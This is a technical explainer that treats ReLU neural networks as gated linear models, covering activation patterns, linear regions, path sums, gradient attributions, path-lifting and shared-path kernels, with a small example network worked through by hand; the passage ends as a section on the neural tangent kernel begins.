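# ReLU networks as gated linear models: active paths, subnetworks and path-based explanations

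## Gates, paths and the part of the network an input uses

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is an artificial neural network in which each unit either passes on the number it has computed or outputs zero. The input determines which units output zero, so each input uses only part of the network. Even in a network with millions of weights, that part computes a linear function, which is a weighted sum of the input numbers, possibly plus a constant.

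Kunihiko Fukushima used the ReLU function in 1969 to extract visual features, and it became common in neural networks around 2010. Since then, researchers have used its on/off behaviour to prove theorems about training, run experiments that freeze or swap the states of units, and build methods for explaining individual predictions.

### Units, weights and gates

A feedforward network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and passes it through layers of units from input to output. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds another number, its bias, to get its pre-activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the training examples. After training, the weights and biases are the same for every input.

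The course text *Neural Networks* gives a numerical example. The input is a flower whose four standardized measurements are 0.5, −1.0, 2.0 and 1.5. One hidden unit has the weights 1, 0.5, 0 and 1 and a bias of 0.1, so its pre-activation is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. Another unit, with the weights 0, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 and a bias of 0, has a pre-activation of −0.75.

If the units did nothing else, extra layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Something non-linear has to come between the layers, and in a ReLU network it is this function:

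ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The flower's 1.6 stays 1.6, and its −0.75 becomes 0. The same function has a second form, which Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, take as their starting point:

ReLU(z) = z · G(z), where G(z) = 1 if z > 0 and G(z) = 0 otherwise

For positive z the product is z · 1 = z, and otherwise it is z · 0 = 0, so the two forms always agree. G is the unit's gate, a switch that accounts for all of the unit's non-linearity. Once the gate's state is fixed, the unit just multiplies z by 1 or 0, which is linear.

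### An example network

A network small enough to run by hand shows the rest. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden layers and no biases:

- First layer: u1 = x1, u2 = x2, u3 = x1 − x2
- Second layer: v1 = u1 + u2 − u3, v2 = u1 − 2u2 + u3
- Output: y = 2v1 − v2

These formulas give the pre-activations. ReLU then acts on every u and every v before the value moves on, but not on y.

For the input a = (2, 1), the first layer gives 2, 1 and 1, which are all positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The second layer gives v1 = 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and v2 = 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. ReLU leaves these unchanged too, and the output is y = 4 − 1 = 3.

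For b = (1, 2), the first two units give 1 and 2, but u3 = 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. So v1 = 1 + 2 − 0 = 3, and v2 = 1 − 4 + 0 = −3, which also becomes 0. The output is y = 6 − 0 = 6.

| Unit | Pre-activation for a | Gate for a | Pre-activation for b | Gate for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| u3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| v1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| v2 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
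| Output y | 3 | | 6 | |

An input's activation pattern is the list of all its gate states. In the order of the table, a has the pattern 11111 and b has 11010. The active subnetwork consists of the units whose gates are 1 and the weights between them. It is the whole network for a, but for b it includes only the units u1, u2 and v1. Deleting the other two units would not change b's output of 6.

A path is a route from one input coordinate to the output that goes through one unit in each hidden layer, such as x1 → u3 → v2 → y. With two inputs, three units and then two units, there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 paths. This count treats the layers as fully connected, so it includes paths through the links from x2 to u1 and from x1 to u2, which have weight 0. A path is active when every gate along it is 1. All 12 paths are active for a, but only the four that run from x1 or x2 through u1 or u2 and then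 v1 are active for b. Two of those four contain a zero weight, so x1 → u1 → v1 → y and x2 → u2 → v1 → y produce the whole output. In general, a ReLU network's output, biases aside, is exactly the sum of its active paths' contributions.

### Linear regions

Other inputs share a's activation pattern. Suppose all five gates are on, and put the first layer's formulas into the second: v1 = x1 + x2 − (x1 − x2) = 2x2, and v2 = x1 − 2x2 + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 − 3x2. The output is then y = −2x1 + 7x2. This holds wherever the five pre-activations really are positive, which comes down to x2 > 0 and x1 > 1.5 · x2. The set of all inputs with one activation pattern is a linear region, and on it the network is a single linear function (strictly an affine one, if biases add a constant). Five gates could in principle form 32 patterns. In this network seven occur:

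| Inputs | Pattern | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| x2 > 0 and x1 > 1.5 · x2 (includes a) | 11111 | −2x1 + 7x2 |
| x2 > 0 and x2 < x1 ≤ 1.5 · x2 | 11110 | 4x2 |
| 0 < x1 ≤ x2 (includes b) | 11010 | 2x1 + 2x2 |
| x1 ≤ 0 < x2 | 01010 | 2x2 |
| x1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0 | 00000 | 0 |
| x2 < x1 ≤ 0 | 00101 | x2 − x1 |
| x2 ≤ 0 < x1 | 10101 | x2 − 2x1 |

In the plane, these regions are wedges that meet at the origin. More generally, *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) notes that the regions of any ReLU network without biases are cones. Multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation by the same number, so no gate changes. For example, (4, 2) has the same pattern as a and twice its output. Biases move the boundaries away from the origin, and the regions become polyhedra of various shapes.

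*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six common definitions of "linear region", no two of them equivalent. Some definitions use the activation pattern, while others use only the function, regardless of which units produced it. In the paper's small example network, also with two inputs and no biases, the activation-pattern definition gives seven regions, and three of the other definitions give three. Different patterns can yield the same function, so the pattern provides more information about the mechanism than the function alone. The paper also proves that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with a single hidden layer, so there is almost certainly no efficient general method. A complete table like the one above is practical only for very small networks.

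### Where the idea came from

*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), by Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, describes how an input selects part of a network. They wrote that the only non-linearity comes from "path selection", meaning the choice of a whole set of active units rather than of single routes. Once the input has fixed that set, the output is a linear function of the input. Following Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, they described the network as "an exponential number of linear models that share parameters".

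Glorot and colleagues were mainly interested in sparsity, meaning representations in which many values are exactly zero. After random initialization, about half of the hidden units output zero, and a penalty during training can push that share much higher. They trained 200 networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with penalties of different strengths, and accuracy did not suffer until around 85% of the values were zero. So a network can classify digits well with most of its units off for any given image.

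Hard zeros could hurt learning, because a unit that is off also blocks the training signal that passes backwards through it. A comparison of ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of the same curve that never quite reaches zero, tested this concern. When networks trained from scratch on labelled data, ReLU had the lower test error on all four image datasets (1.43% against 1.77% on MNIST). With an unsupervised training stage beforehand, the results were mixed. The hard zeros did no visible harm to learning in these small networks, which had two or three hidden layers.

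Three years later, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) studied the subnetworks themselves in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*. They grouped ReLU with maxout and local winner-take-all, in which small groups of units compete and only the largest value is passed on. ReLU fits this family if its weighted sum is treated as competing with a fixed value of 0. They described such a network as a "model of models", because training fits many linear subnetworks at once, all sharing the same weights, and each new input activates one of them. They recorded the subnetworks as strings of 0s and 1s, equivalent to activation patterns, and conjectured that similar inputs activate similar subnetworks. In their MNIST plots the strings clustered by digit, which fits the conjecture.

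### Gradients and attribution maps

The gradient of an output lists, for each input coordinate, the rate at which the output changes when only that coordinate changes slightly. Inside a linear region, these rates are the coefficients of the linear function, so finding them requires no calculus. At point a, the gradient is (−2, 7), so raising x1 by 0.01 lowers y by 0.02. At point b, it is (2, 2).

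In a large network nobody writes out the linear function. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying by the weights as it goes. At each ReLU it multiplies by the slope of the function, which is 1 where the unit is on and 0 where it is off. That slope is the gate again. A closed gate therefore stops the forward value and the backward signal alike. (At a pre-activation of exactly zero the slope does not exist, and software picks a value, usually 0.)

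An attribution map scores each input coordinate by how much it contributed to an output. For an image, the scores form a picture with one value per pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed using the gradient to compute these scores, arguing from the linear case. If a classifier's score for "dog" is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network has no single set of weights like that, so they approximated it by a linear function near the image and used the size of the gradient at each pixel, ignoring signs, as the measure of importance. For a network made only of weighted sums, biases and ReLUs, this linear function matches the network exactly until a gate flips.

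Simonyan and colleagues tested whether these maps were related to the objects in the pictures by using them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localization contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right. Their network was trained only on image labels, not object positions, so the gradient does carry some information about where an object is. It is harder to say how much, because a separate step that grouped pixels by colour turned each map into a box. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

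### Two uses and one question

One use of active paths is to explain a single prediction. Fixing the gates at their values for that input turns the network into a linear model whose coefficients can be inspected. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) argue in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* that the linear map a deep network applies to an input should play the same role as the weight vector in a linear model. The other use is to compare two predictions. Lakshminarayanan and Singh count the paths that are active for both inputs and base a similarity measure on that count.

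Both uses begin with an exact description, but that does not obviously make it a good explanation. In the example network, the coefficient of x1 at a is −2. If x1 falls from 2 to 1.4 while x2 stays at 1, v2 switches off and the coefficient becomes 0. If x1 falls to 0.9, u3 switches off too and the coefficient becomes +2. Increasing x1 can therefore lower the output, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on the input. A reader who knows only one of these effects will be wrong about nearby inputs.

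The description also treats the gates as given. With a's gates, the same weights would give b an output of −2 · 1 + 7 · 2 = 12 instead of 6. The output is lower because u3 and v2 are off for b, but a list of b's active units and paths omits both units and the reason they are off.

Cheng, Na and Li (2026) point out in *REALM* that the number of regions can grow rapidly with depth and that a trained network may have nearly one activation pattern per input. An explanation tied to a single region is then so local that it is hard to compare with any other. Their method merges many regions into a few and fits one linear model to each, so it is no longer exact. Satkiewicz and colleagues, who favor the linear view, concede that the exact map can be "algebraically faithful" and still look like noise, because a small change in the input may remove or restore whole components of it. The algebra is not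 in dispute, but it is still unclear when a correct description of a computation also explains it.

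## The network's output as a sum over active paths

A ReLU network's output equals the sum of its active paths' contributions. We can prove this in a few lines by writing each layer as two multiplications, one by the weights and one by the gates, and then expanding the product.

### From layers to paths

A layer's weights form a matrix with one row per unit and one column per number the unit receives. In the example network, the first layer's matrix W1 has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The second layer's matrix W2 has the rows (1, 1, −1) and (1, −2, 1), and the output's matrix W3 has the single row (2, −1). Multiplying W1 by an input gives the first layer's three pre-activations.

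ReLU then multiplies each pre-activation by its gate, and a matrix can do that too. G1(x) has the first layer's gates for the input x along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the black box*, writes a whole ReLU network in this form. For the example network it is:

y = W3 · G2(x) · W2 · G1(x) · W1 · x

The matrices are applied from right to left, with G1 and G2 in place of the ReLUs. For any one input, G1 and G2 are fixed matrices of ones and zeros, so the five matrices multiply into a single row of coefficients, which is the local linear map.

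For b = (1, 2), G1 has the diagonal (1, 1, 0) and G2 has (1, 0). G1 zeroes the third row of W1, and multiplying W2 by the result gives the rows (1, 1) and (1, −2). G2 then zeroes the second row and W3 doubles the first, which gives (2, 2), so y = 2x1 + 2x2. For a = (2, 1), every gate is on and the product of the weight matrices is (−2, 7), so y = −2x1 + 7x2.

The paths appear when the matrix product is written out in full. Every entry of a product of matrices is a sum of products of their entries, so the formula above is the same as:

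y = Σ x[i] · W1[j, i] · G1[j] · W2[k, j] · G2[k] · W3[k]

The sum runs over every input coordinate i, first-layer unit j and second-layer unit k, and each choice of the three defines a path. Each term is the product of the input value at the start of its path and all the weights and gates along it. A single closed gate makes the term zero, so only active paths contribute to the sum. The same argument holds for deeper networks, with one more index for each extra layer.

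Lakshminarayanan and Singh regroup the factors of each term. For a path p they define two numbers:

- Path feature: φ(p) = the input value at the start of p × the gates along p
- Path weight: v(p) = the product of the weights along p (their term is "neural path value")

The output is then y = Σ φ(p) · v(p) over all paths. This sum is an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Their Proposition 2.1 gives this formula for fully connected networks without biases. Their similarity measure, based on shared paths, is the inner product of two inputs' path features.

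The regrouping only partly separates the input from the weights. Path weights depend only on the network's weights, but path features depend on both the input and the weights, because the weights help determine the gates. The network is linear in its path features, but computing those features requires knowing the gates. *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (Verbockhaven, 2026) proves a more careful version of this linearity. For a finite set of inputs and almost any setting of the weights, a small enough change to the weights flips no gates, so the outputs are linear in the path weights within that neighbourhood. They are not linear in the individual weights, which multiply one another along each path.

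### The example, path by path

Four of the example network's twelve paths run through a connection of weight 0 and never contribute anything. The other eight are:

| Path | Path weight | Contribution for a = (2, 1) | Contribution for b = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → u1 → v1 → y | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| x1 → u1 → v2 → y | −1 | −2 | inactive |
| x1 → u3 → v1 → y | −2 | −4 | inactive |
| x1 → u3 → v2 → y | −1 | −2 | inactive |
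| x2 → u2 → v1 → y | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x2 → u2 → v2 → y | 2 | 2 | inactive |
| x2 → u3 → v1 → y | 2 | 2 | inactive |
| x2 → u3 → v2 → y | 1 | 1 | inactive |
| Sum | | 3 | 6 |

The other two active paths for b, x1 → u2 → v1 → y and x2 → u1 → v1 → y, each contribute 0 because they are among the four with a zero weight.

The coefficient of x1 is −2 at a but +2 at b because different sets of paths from x1 are active. The path x1 → u1 → v1 → y has weight 2 and is active for both inputs. For a, three more paths from x1 are active, with weights −1, −2 and −1, which brings the sum to −2.

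The sum also hides how much the path contributions cancel. For a, the positive contributions add up to 11 and the negative ones to −8, leaving an output of 3. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) treats this kind of cancellation as a reason to explain predictions with selected paths instead of the full sum.

### Biases start shorter paths

So far the example has had no biases. A bias enters the network at its own unit and reaches the output through the same connections and gates as other signals, so it starts its own paths, which are shorter than those from the input. Lim and colleagues write out the full expansion, with one group of terms for the paths from the input, another for each layer's biases, and a final term for the output's own bias, which passes through no gates. A common method, used by both Verbockhaven and Satkiewicz, is to treat a bias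 as the weight on an extra input whose value is always 1, so that the path sum needs no separate rule for biases.

Suppose u3 has a bias of 0.5. For a, its pre-activation rises from 1 to 1.5, and all five gates stay on. The bias starts two paths:

- u3 → v1 → y contributes 0.5 · (−1) · 2 = −1
- u3 → v2 → y contributes 0.5 · 1 · (−1) = −0.5

The output falls from 3 to 1.5. For b, the pre-activation of u3 rises from −1 to −0.5, so the gate stays closed and the output is still 6. The same bias adds −1.5 to the output for one input and 0 for the other, so a network's biases cannot be merged into one constant that holds for all inputs.

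### Convolution, pooling and skip connections

Networks that people use in practice have more kinds of parts than the example. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended the path sum to any wiring without loops, which covers standard image classifiers such as ResNet and VGG. Most of the parts fit in easily:

- A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. It is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat, so one weight turns up in many different paths.
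- A skip connection carries a value past one or more layers. It adds paths that visit fewer units.
- Average-pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights. Batch normalization, once training is over, multiplies by one fixed number and adds another, so it amounts to more weights and biases.

A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs, so it needs a new kind of gate, one on each incoming connection that is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the others. If two inputs tie for largest, Gonon and colleagues choose the first in a fixed order.

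Their proof does not need layers because it uses induction over the units, from the inputs to the output, in the order in which the network computes them. Suppose the path sum holds for every unit that feeds into a unit v. The output of v is its gate times the sum of its bias and the weighted incoming values. Replacing each incoming value with its path sum makes every path one step longer, which multiplies the path's weight by the connection's weight and its activity by the gate of v. The bias of v adds one new path that starts at v.

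This framework does not cover attention, the central operation of language models. Attention computes its connection strengths from the input, so they are neither fixed weights nor on/off gates.

### Too many paths to list

In a fully connected network, the number of paths to one output is the number of input coordinates times the product of the hidden layer widths. With d inputs and L hidden layers of w units each, there are d · w^L paths to each output. Each additional hidden layer of w units adds w^2 weights and multiplies the number of paths by w.

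Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, counted the paths to all outputs, including those that start at biases, in several networks that take 32-by-32-pixel colour images.

| Network | Parameters | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 500 units | 2.0 million | 3.84 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 2.24 × 10⁵³ |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 million | 5.89 × 10⁵⁴ |
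| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 1.19 × 10¹⁰⁰ |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2.64 × 10¹³⁶ |

At a billion paths per second, listing the first network's paths would take about an hour, while listing ResNet-18's would take about 7 × 10³⁶ years. Depth affects the number of paths far more than parameter count does. For example, VGG-16 has more than five times as many parameters as ResNet-50 but far fewer paths.

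A method from Gonon and colleagues counts the paths in a single run of the network. When every parameter and input value is set to 1, each path contributes exactly 1, so the output is the number of paths. In the example network (without biases), each first-layer unit gives 1 + 1 = 2, each second-layer unit gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and the output is 6 + 6 = 12. Max-pooling units would discard paths, so for this count they have to sum their inputs instead.

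Adding up the active paths of a real input is just as cheap, because paths share most of their steps. Everything that leaves u3 can be added up once, and every path that arrives at u3 can use the total. Backpropagation does exactly this. For a, it starts at the output with the value 1 and works backwards:

- v1 gets 2 and v2 gets −1, their weights into y.
- u1 gets 1 · 2 + 1 · (−1) = 1.
- u2 gets 1 · 2 + (−2) · (−1) = 4.
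- u3 gets (−1) · 2 + 1 · (−1) = −3.
- x1 gets 1 · 1 + 0 · 4 + 1 · (−3) = −2.
- x2 gets 0 · 1 + 1 · 4 + (−1) · (−3) = 7.

The number at each unit is the total weight of all active paths from that unit to the output. A unit with a closed gate would get 0. At the inputs, the result is (−2, 7), which is both the local linear map and the gradient. So the gradient with respect to one input coordinate is the sum of the weights of all active paths that start there, and one backward pass computes it without listing the paths. Satkiewicz calls the result a pullback because the backward pass carries a direction at the output back to the input through the local linear map.

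Because of this equality, adding up all the active paths from each pixel of an image gives the same noisy gradient map that researchers were already using in 2013. A path-based method can improve on that map only by leaving some paths out, weighting them differently or comparing them between inputs.

### What gradient times input leaves out

Multiplying each coordinate's gradient by its input value is a popular way to make an attribution map. In a network without biases, these products add up to the output. At the input a, they are −2 · 2 = −4 and 7 · 1 = 7, which sum to 3. With the bias of 0.5 on u3, the products are still −4 and 7, but the output is 1.5. The difference of −1.5 comes from the paths that start at the bias, which contain no input coordinate.

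Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, add the missing part. Their result, for a ReLU network with input x and biases b, is:

f(x) = (gradient with respect to x) · x + (gradient with respect to b) · b

The second term gives each bias its own score, the sum of the contributions of all the paths that start there. This score is the bias multiplied by the value that the backward pass has already computed at its unit. In the example, the value at u3 was −3 and the bias is 0.5, so the score is −3 · 0.5 = −1.5.

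Gradient times input can miss the entire output. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The ReLU is off, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, yet the output is 1. Their method attributes all of this output to the constant 1 in the function. They also observe that in practical networks, the constants that batch normalization introduces are often much larger than the ordinary biases. The omission may therefore be large in those networks too.

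They also prove that no attribution map can avoid the problem in general. They ask for two properties. The scores should stay the same throughout a linear region, since the linear function does, and it should be possible to recover the output from the scores and the input. A map with one score per input coordinate cannot always have both, because a linear function of D inputs has D coefficients and a constant, and D scores have no room for the constant. Gradients have the first property. Integrated gradients, a well-known method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, has the second. Their example is a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives the point (4, 4) the scores 10 and 6, and the point (1.5, 1.5) the scores 2.5 and 3.5. The ranking of the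 two inputs reverses, although the same formula, 3x1 + x2, holds at both points. (The function is 0 everywhere else and so has sudden jumps, which no ReLU network can reproduce. The averaging effect does not depend on them.)

A network without biases has no constant term, so the plain gradient has both properties. With biases, the full set of scores also has both, but it contains one entry for every input coordinate and every bias, which is a lot to inspect. For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the scores into a single picture, called FullGrad, by taking absolute values, rescaling each layer's map and adding the maps together. The picture no longer adds up to the network's output, so it loses the exactness of the formula. FullGrad did better than existing methods in two tests that remove pixels and measure the effect, but Srinivas and Fleuret concede that removing pixels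 can create artifacts and that retraining a network afterwards can make it rely on parts of the image it had previously ignored.

### Rescaling and path-lifting

The individual weights of a ReLU network are partly arbitrary. If u3 in the example has no bias, doubling its incoming weights from (1, −1) to (2, −2) doubles its pre-activation for every input but keeps its sign, so its gate doesn't change. Halving its outgoing weights, from −1 and 1 to −0.5 and 0.5, then gives each unit in the next layer the same input as before. The path x1 → u3 → v1 → y had the weight 1 · (−1) · 2 = −2, and now it has 2 · (−0.5) · 2 = −2. This rescaling works with any positive factor at any hidden unit, provided that the unit's bias is multiplied by the factor too, because the factor cancels in every path through the unit.

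A large weight therefore means little by itself, since rescaling can make it arbitrarily small. Rescaling does not change the path weights. The list of all path weights, including those of the bias paths, is called the path-lifting of the network and is usually written Φ(θ), where θ stands for the weights and biases.

However, path weights cannot vary independently. In ResNet-18, fewer than 12 million parameters determine more than 10⁵³ path weights. Verbockhaven gives an elementary proof that, when the parameters change slightly, the number of independent directions in which the path weights can move equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A network with the example's shape and no zero weights has 14 weights and five hidden units, so its 12 path weights can move in nine independent directions. The other five parameter directions are rescalings, one per hidden unit,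 and at least for small changes, rescalings are the only parameter changes that leave the path weights unchanged.

Even the complete list of path weights does not determine the function. Lebeurrier and colleagues discuss a network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = u · ReLU(vx + w), whose path weights are uv and uw. With u = 1, v = 1 and w = 0, the path weights are 1 and 0, and f(3) = 3. With u = −1, v = −1 and w = 0, the path weights are again 1 and 0, but the unit is off for positive inputs, so f(3) = 0. The signs of the individual weights are also needed because they affect which gates open, whereas a path weight only describes what a path does when it is active.

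Recent work on path-lifting is mostly about training. Two networks that differ only by a rescaling compute the same function, but they learn differently. Suppose a path consists of two weights, u and v, and its gate stays open. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the path weight uv changes at a speed proportional to u² + v². If u = v = 1, this sum is 2. If u = 10 and v = 0.1, the path weight is still 1, but the sum is about 100, so the path weight changes about 50 times as fast.

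*Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, 2025) uses the fact that this kind of training leaves certain quantities unchanged. In the two-weight case, u² − v² stays at its starting value. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit has one such quantity, the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights, counting any bias as incoming. Once u² − v² is known, uv determines u² + v², so the path weight's motion can be described without tracking u and v separately. The paper proves a similar result for ReLU networks of any depth, for a set of starting points that includes some arbitrarily close to every possible starting point.

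Lebeurrier and colleagues used the same symmetry in a practical method, PathCond. Before training, it rescales the units so that ordinary gradient descent on the weights approximates gradient descent on the path weights as closely as possible. With PathCond, fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer passes through the data. A convolutional network reached a best test accuracy of 80%, against 77% for both standard initialization and an earlier rescaling method. The benefit was largest at small learning rates. These gains are modest and come from small problems, but they suggest that path weights are useful coordinates for studying how a network learns. Faster training doesn't show whether single paths mean anything to a person reading an explanation.

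Path weights have been less successful at explaining why trained networks work on new data. Gonon and colleagues add up the absolute values of all path weights to get the path-norm, which limits how fast the output can change. The path-norm in the example is 13, so if neither input moves by more than 0.1, the output moves by at most 1.3, though the true maximum is 0.9. They use the path-norm to bound how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the bound was about 30 orders of magnitude too loose to match the error they observed. The path-norm counts every path, whether or not any input activates it, and ignores cancellation between positive and negative paths.

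### How much the identity proves

The proof of the path sum doesn't depend on training or data, so the sum is exact even for a network with random weights or one trained on meaningless labels. With random weights, as Lakshminarayanan and Singh point out, a random subnetwork is active and produces a random output. The exact split of a prediction into path contributions is therefore not evidence that the paths correspond to anything in the data. Showing that they do would require comparing trained networks with untrained ones, or altering the gates and measuring how the output changes.

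The list of paths also depends on the particular network, not just on the function it computes. If we replace u3 with two identical copies, each with half the outgoing weights, every output stays the same, but the network now has 16 paths instead of 12, and each contribution through u3 is split in two. Sorting paths by the size of their contributions would then give a different ranking for the same function.

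A contribution also does not necessarily show how the output would change without it. At a, the paths from x1 contribute −4 in total, and the output is 3. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output to 2, whereas subtracting the contribution would give 7. The two differ because moving x1 to 0 closes the gates of u1, u3 and v2, which changes the linear map. At b, subtraction gives the correct result, since x1 contributes 2 and setting it to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 4. The list of contributions does not indicate whether subtraction will give the correct output.

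Large contributions can cancel within a single region. At (1.4, 1), two active paths with non-zero weight start at x1. They contribute 2.8 and −2.8, so the coefficient of x1 is 0.

At the edge of a region, the list of active paths changes abruptly while the output does not. With x2 fixed at 1, the gate of v2 closes when x1 falls to 1.5. Just before that, the four non-zero paths through v2 contribute about −1.5, −1.5, 2 and 1. These nearly cancel, so the output changes smoothly even though all four contributions drop abruptly to zero. The same happens whenever a gate flips, because the unit's pre-activation is zero there and the paths through it therefore sum to zero. As a result, two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs can have noticeably different lists of active paths.

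## Counting the paths two inputs share

We can compare two inputs' active paths by counting the ones they share. Lakshminarayanan and Singh proved that, in very wide networks whose gates stay fixed during training, this count largely determines how training on one input changes the network's output for the other.

### Counting layer by layer

A path is active for both inputs when every unit along it is on for both. In a fully connected network, a path can go from any unit in one layer to any unit in the next, so the choices multiply. If s1 units in the first hidden layer are on for both inputs, s2 in the second and so on, the number of shared paths from any one input coordinate is:

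Λ(x, x′) = s1 · s2 · s3 · …

This is the shared-path count. Every input coordinate starts the same number of shared paths, so the count covers just one of them. In the example network, all five units are on for a = (2, 1), but only u1, u2 and v1 are on for b = (1, 2):

- a with itself: 3 · 2 = 6
- b with itself: 2 · 1 = 2
- a with b: 2 · 1 = 2

An input's count with itself is the number of paths in its active subnetwork. The last two numbers are equal because all of b's active paths are also active for a.

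The product makes the count quick to compute. In a network with three hidden layers of 500 units, each input coordinate starts 125 million paths, but counting the ones two inputs share only requires comparing 1,500 pairs of gates and multiplying three numbers.

Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also consider the set of inputs for which a given path is active. In the example, the paths through u1 and v1 are active wherever x1 and x2 are both positive, an area that covers three of the network's seven linear regions. The shared-path count is the number of paths whose areas contain both inputs. A network with five layers of 16 units has about a million of these areas, compared with 2⁸⁰ conceivable activation patterns. An area can be in separate pieces. Lorik and colleagues give a small ReLU network in which one path is active on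 two separate intervals and inactive between them.

### The neural path kernel

A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their lists of features. The neural path kernel uses path features.

For a path that starts at coordinate i, the two path features multiply to x[i] · x′[i] if the path is active for both inputs, and to 0 otherwise. There are Λ(x, x′) shared paths from that coordinate, so together they add x[i] · x′[i] · Λ(x, x′). Adding up the coordinates gives Lemma 2.1 of Lakshminarayanan and Singh's 2020 paper:

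H(x, x′) = (x · x′) · Λ(x, x′)

In the example, a · a = 5, b · b = 5 and a · b = 4. The kernel values are therefore 5 · 6 = 30 for a with itself, 5 · 2 = 10 for b with itself, and 4 · 2 = 8 for a with b.

Inputs with many active paths get large kernel values, so to compare inputs fairly, we divide by the Euclidean lengths of the two feature lists. This gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. It is 4/5 = 0.80 for the raw inputs and 8/√(30 · 10), or about 0.46, for the path features. The path features are less similar because many paths are active for a but not for b.

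The 0.46 is a product of two numbers, the 0.80 for the raw inputs and a path overlap of 0.58:

path overlap = Λ(x, x′) / √(Λ(x, x) · Λ(x′, x′))

Either factor can make the kernel value small. The inputs (1, 0) and (0.1, −1) have the same activation pattern, so their path overlap is 1, but their cosine similarity is only 0.10. A low kernel value therefore doesn't show that two inputs use different subnetworks. Lorik and colleagues avoid this problem by using Λ alone, which they call the overlap kernel.

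Neither kernel accounts for path weights. Of the four paths that a and b share across both coordinates, two contain a zero weight and so contribute nothing to either output, yet they count as much as the other two.

### Simpler measures of overlap

Two common measures compare the gates without considering paths:

- Hamming similarity is the fraction of gates that have the same state for both inputs.
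- Jaccard similarity is the number of units on for both inputs, divided by the number on for at least one. It ignores units that are off for both, which Hamming similarity counts as agreement.

The Jaccard formula also works for paths. The table compares b with a and with two other inputs, (−1, 1) and (3, −1), whose activation patterns are 01010 and 10101.

| Measure | b and a | b and (−1, 1) | b and (3, −1) |
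|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming similarity | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Jaccard, over units | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Jaccard, over paths | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Path overlap | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Cosine, raw inputs | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Cosine, path features | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0 |

By every gate and path measure, (−1, 1) is closer to b than a is. The cosine of the path features reverses the order because it includes the raw inputs.

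The inputs b and (3, −1) share the unit u1 but no unit in the second layer. Every path passes through the second layer, so no path is active for both inputs, and the product is 1 · 0 = 0. *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021) contrasts this product with joining each input's gates into one list and taking the inner product of the two lists, which would add the layers' counts and give 1 + 0 = 1.

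The difference between path overlap and unit-level similarity grows with depth. Suppose a network has ten hidden layers of 100 units, and two inputs each turn on 50 units per layer, 40 of them in common. The Hamming similarity is 0.80 and the Jaccard similarity over units is 0.67, but the path overlap is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If the inputs instead match in nine layers and turn on opposite halves of the tenth, the Hamming similarity is 0.90 and the path overlap is 0. The inputs share no active paths in this case, but the path overlap is a poor summary of their similarity because they agree on 900 of 1,000 gates.

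### The neural tangent kernel

The reason to count paths anyway comes from a theorem about training. The theorem involves a different kernel, which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced to describe how training on one input changes a network's output for another.

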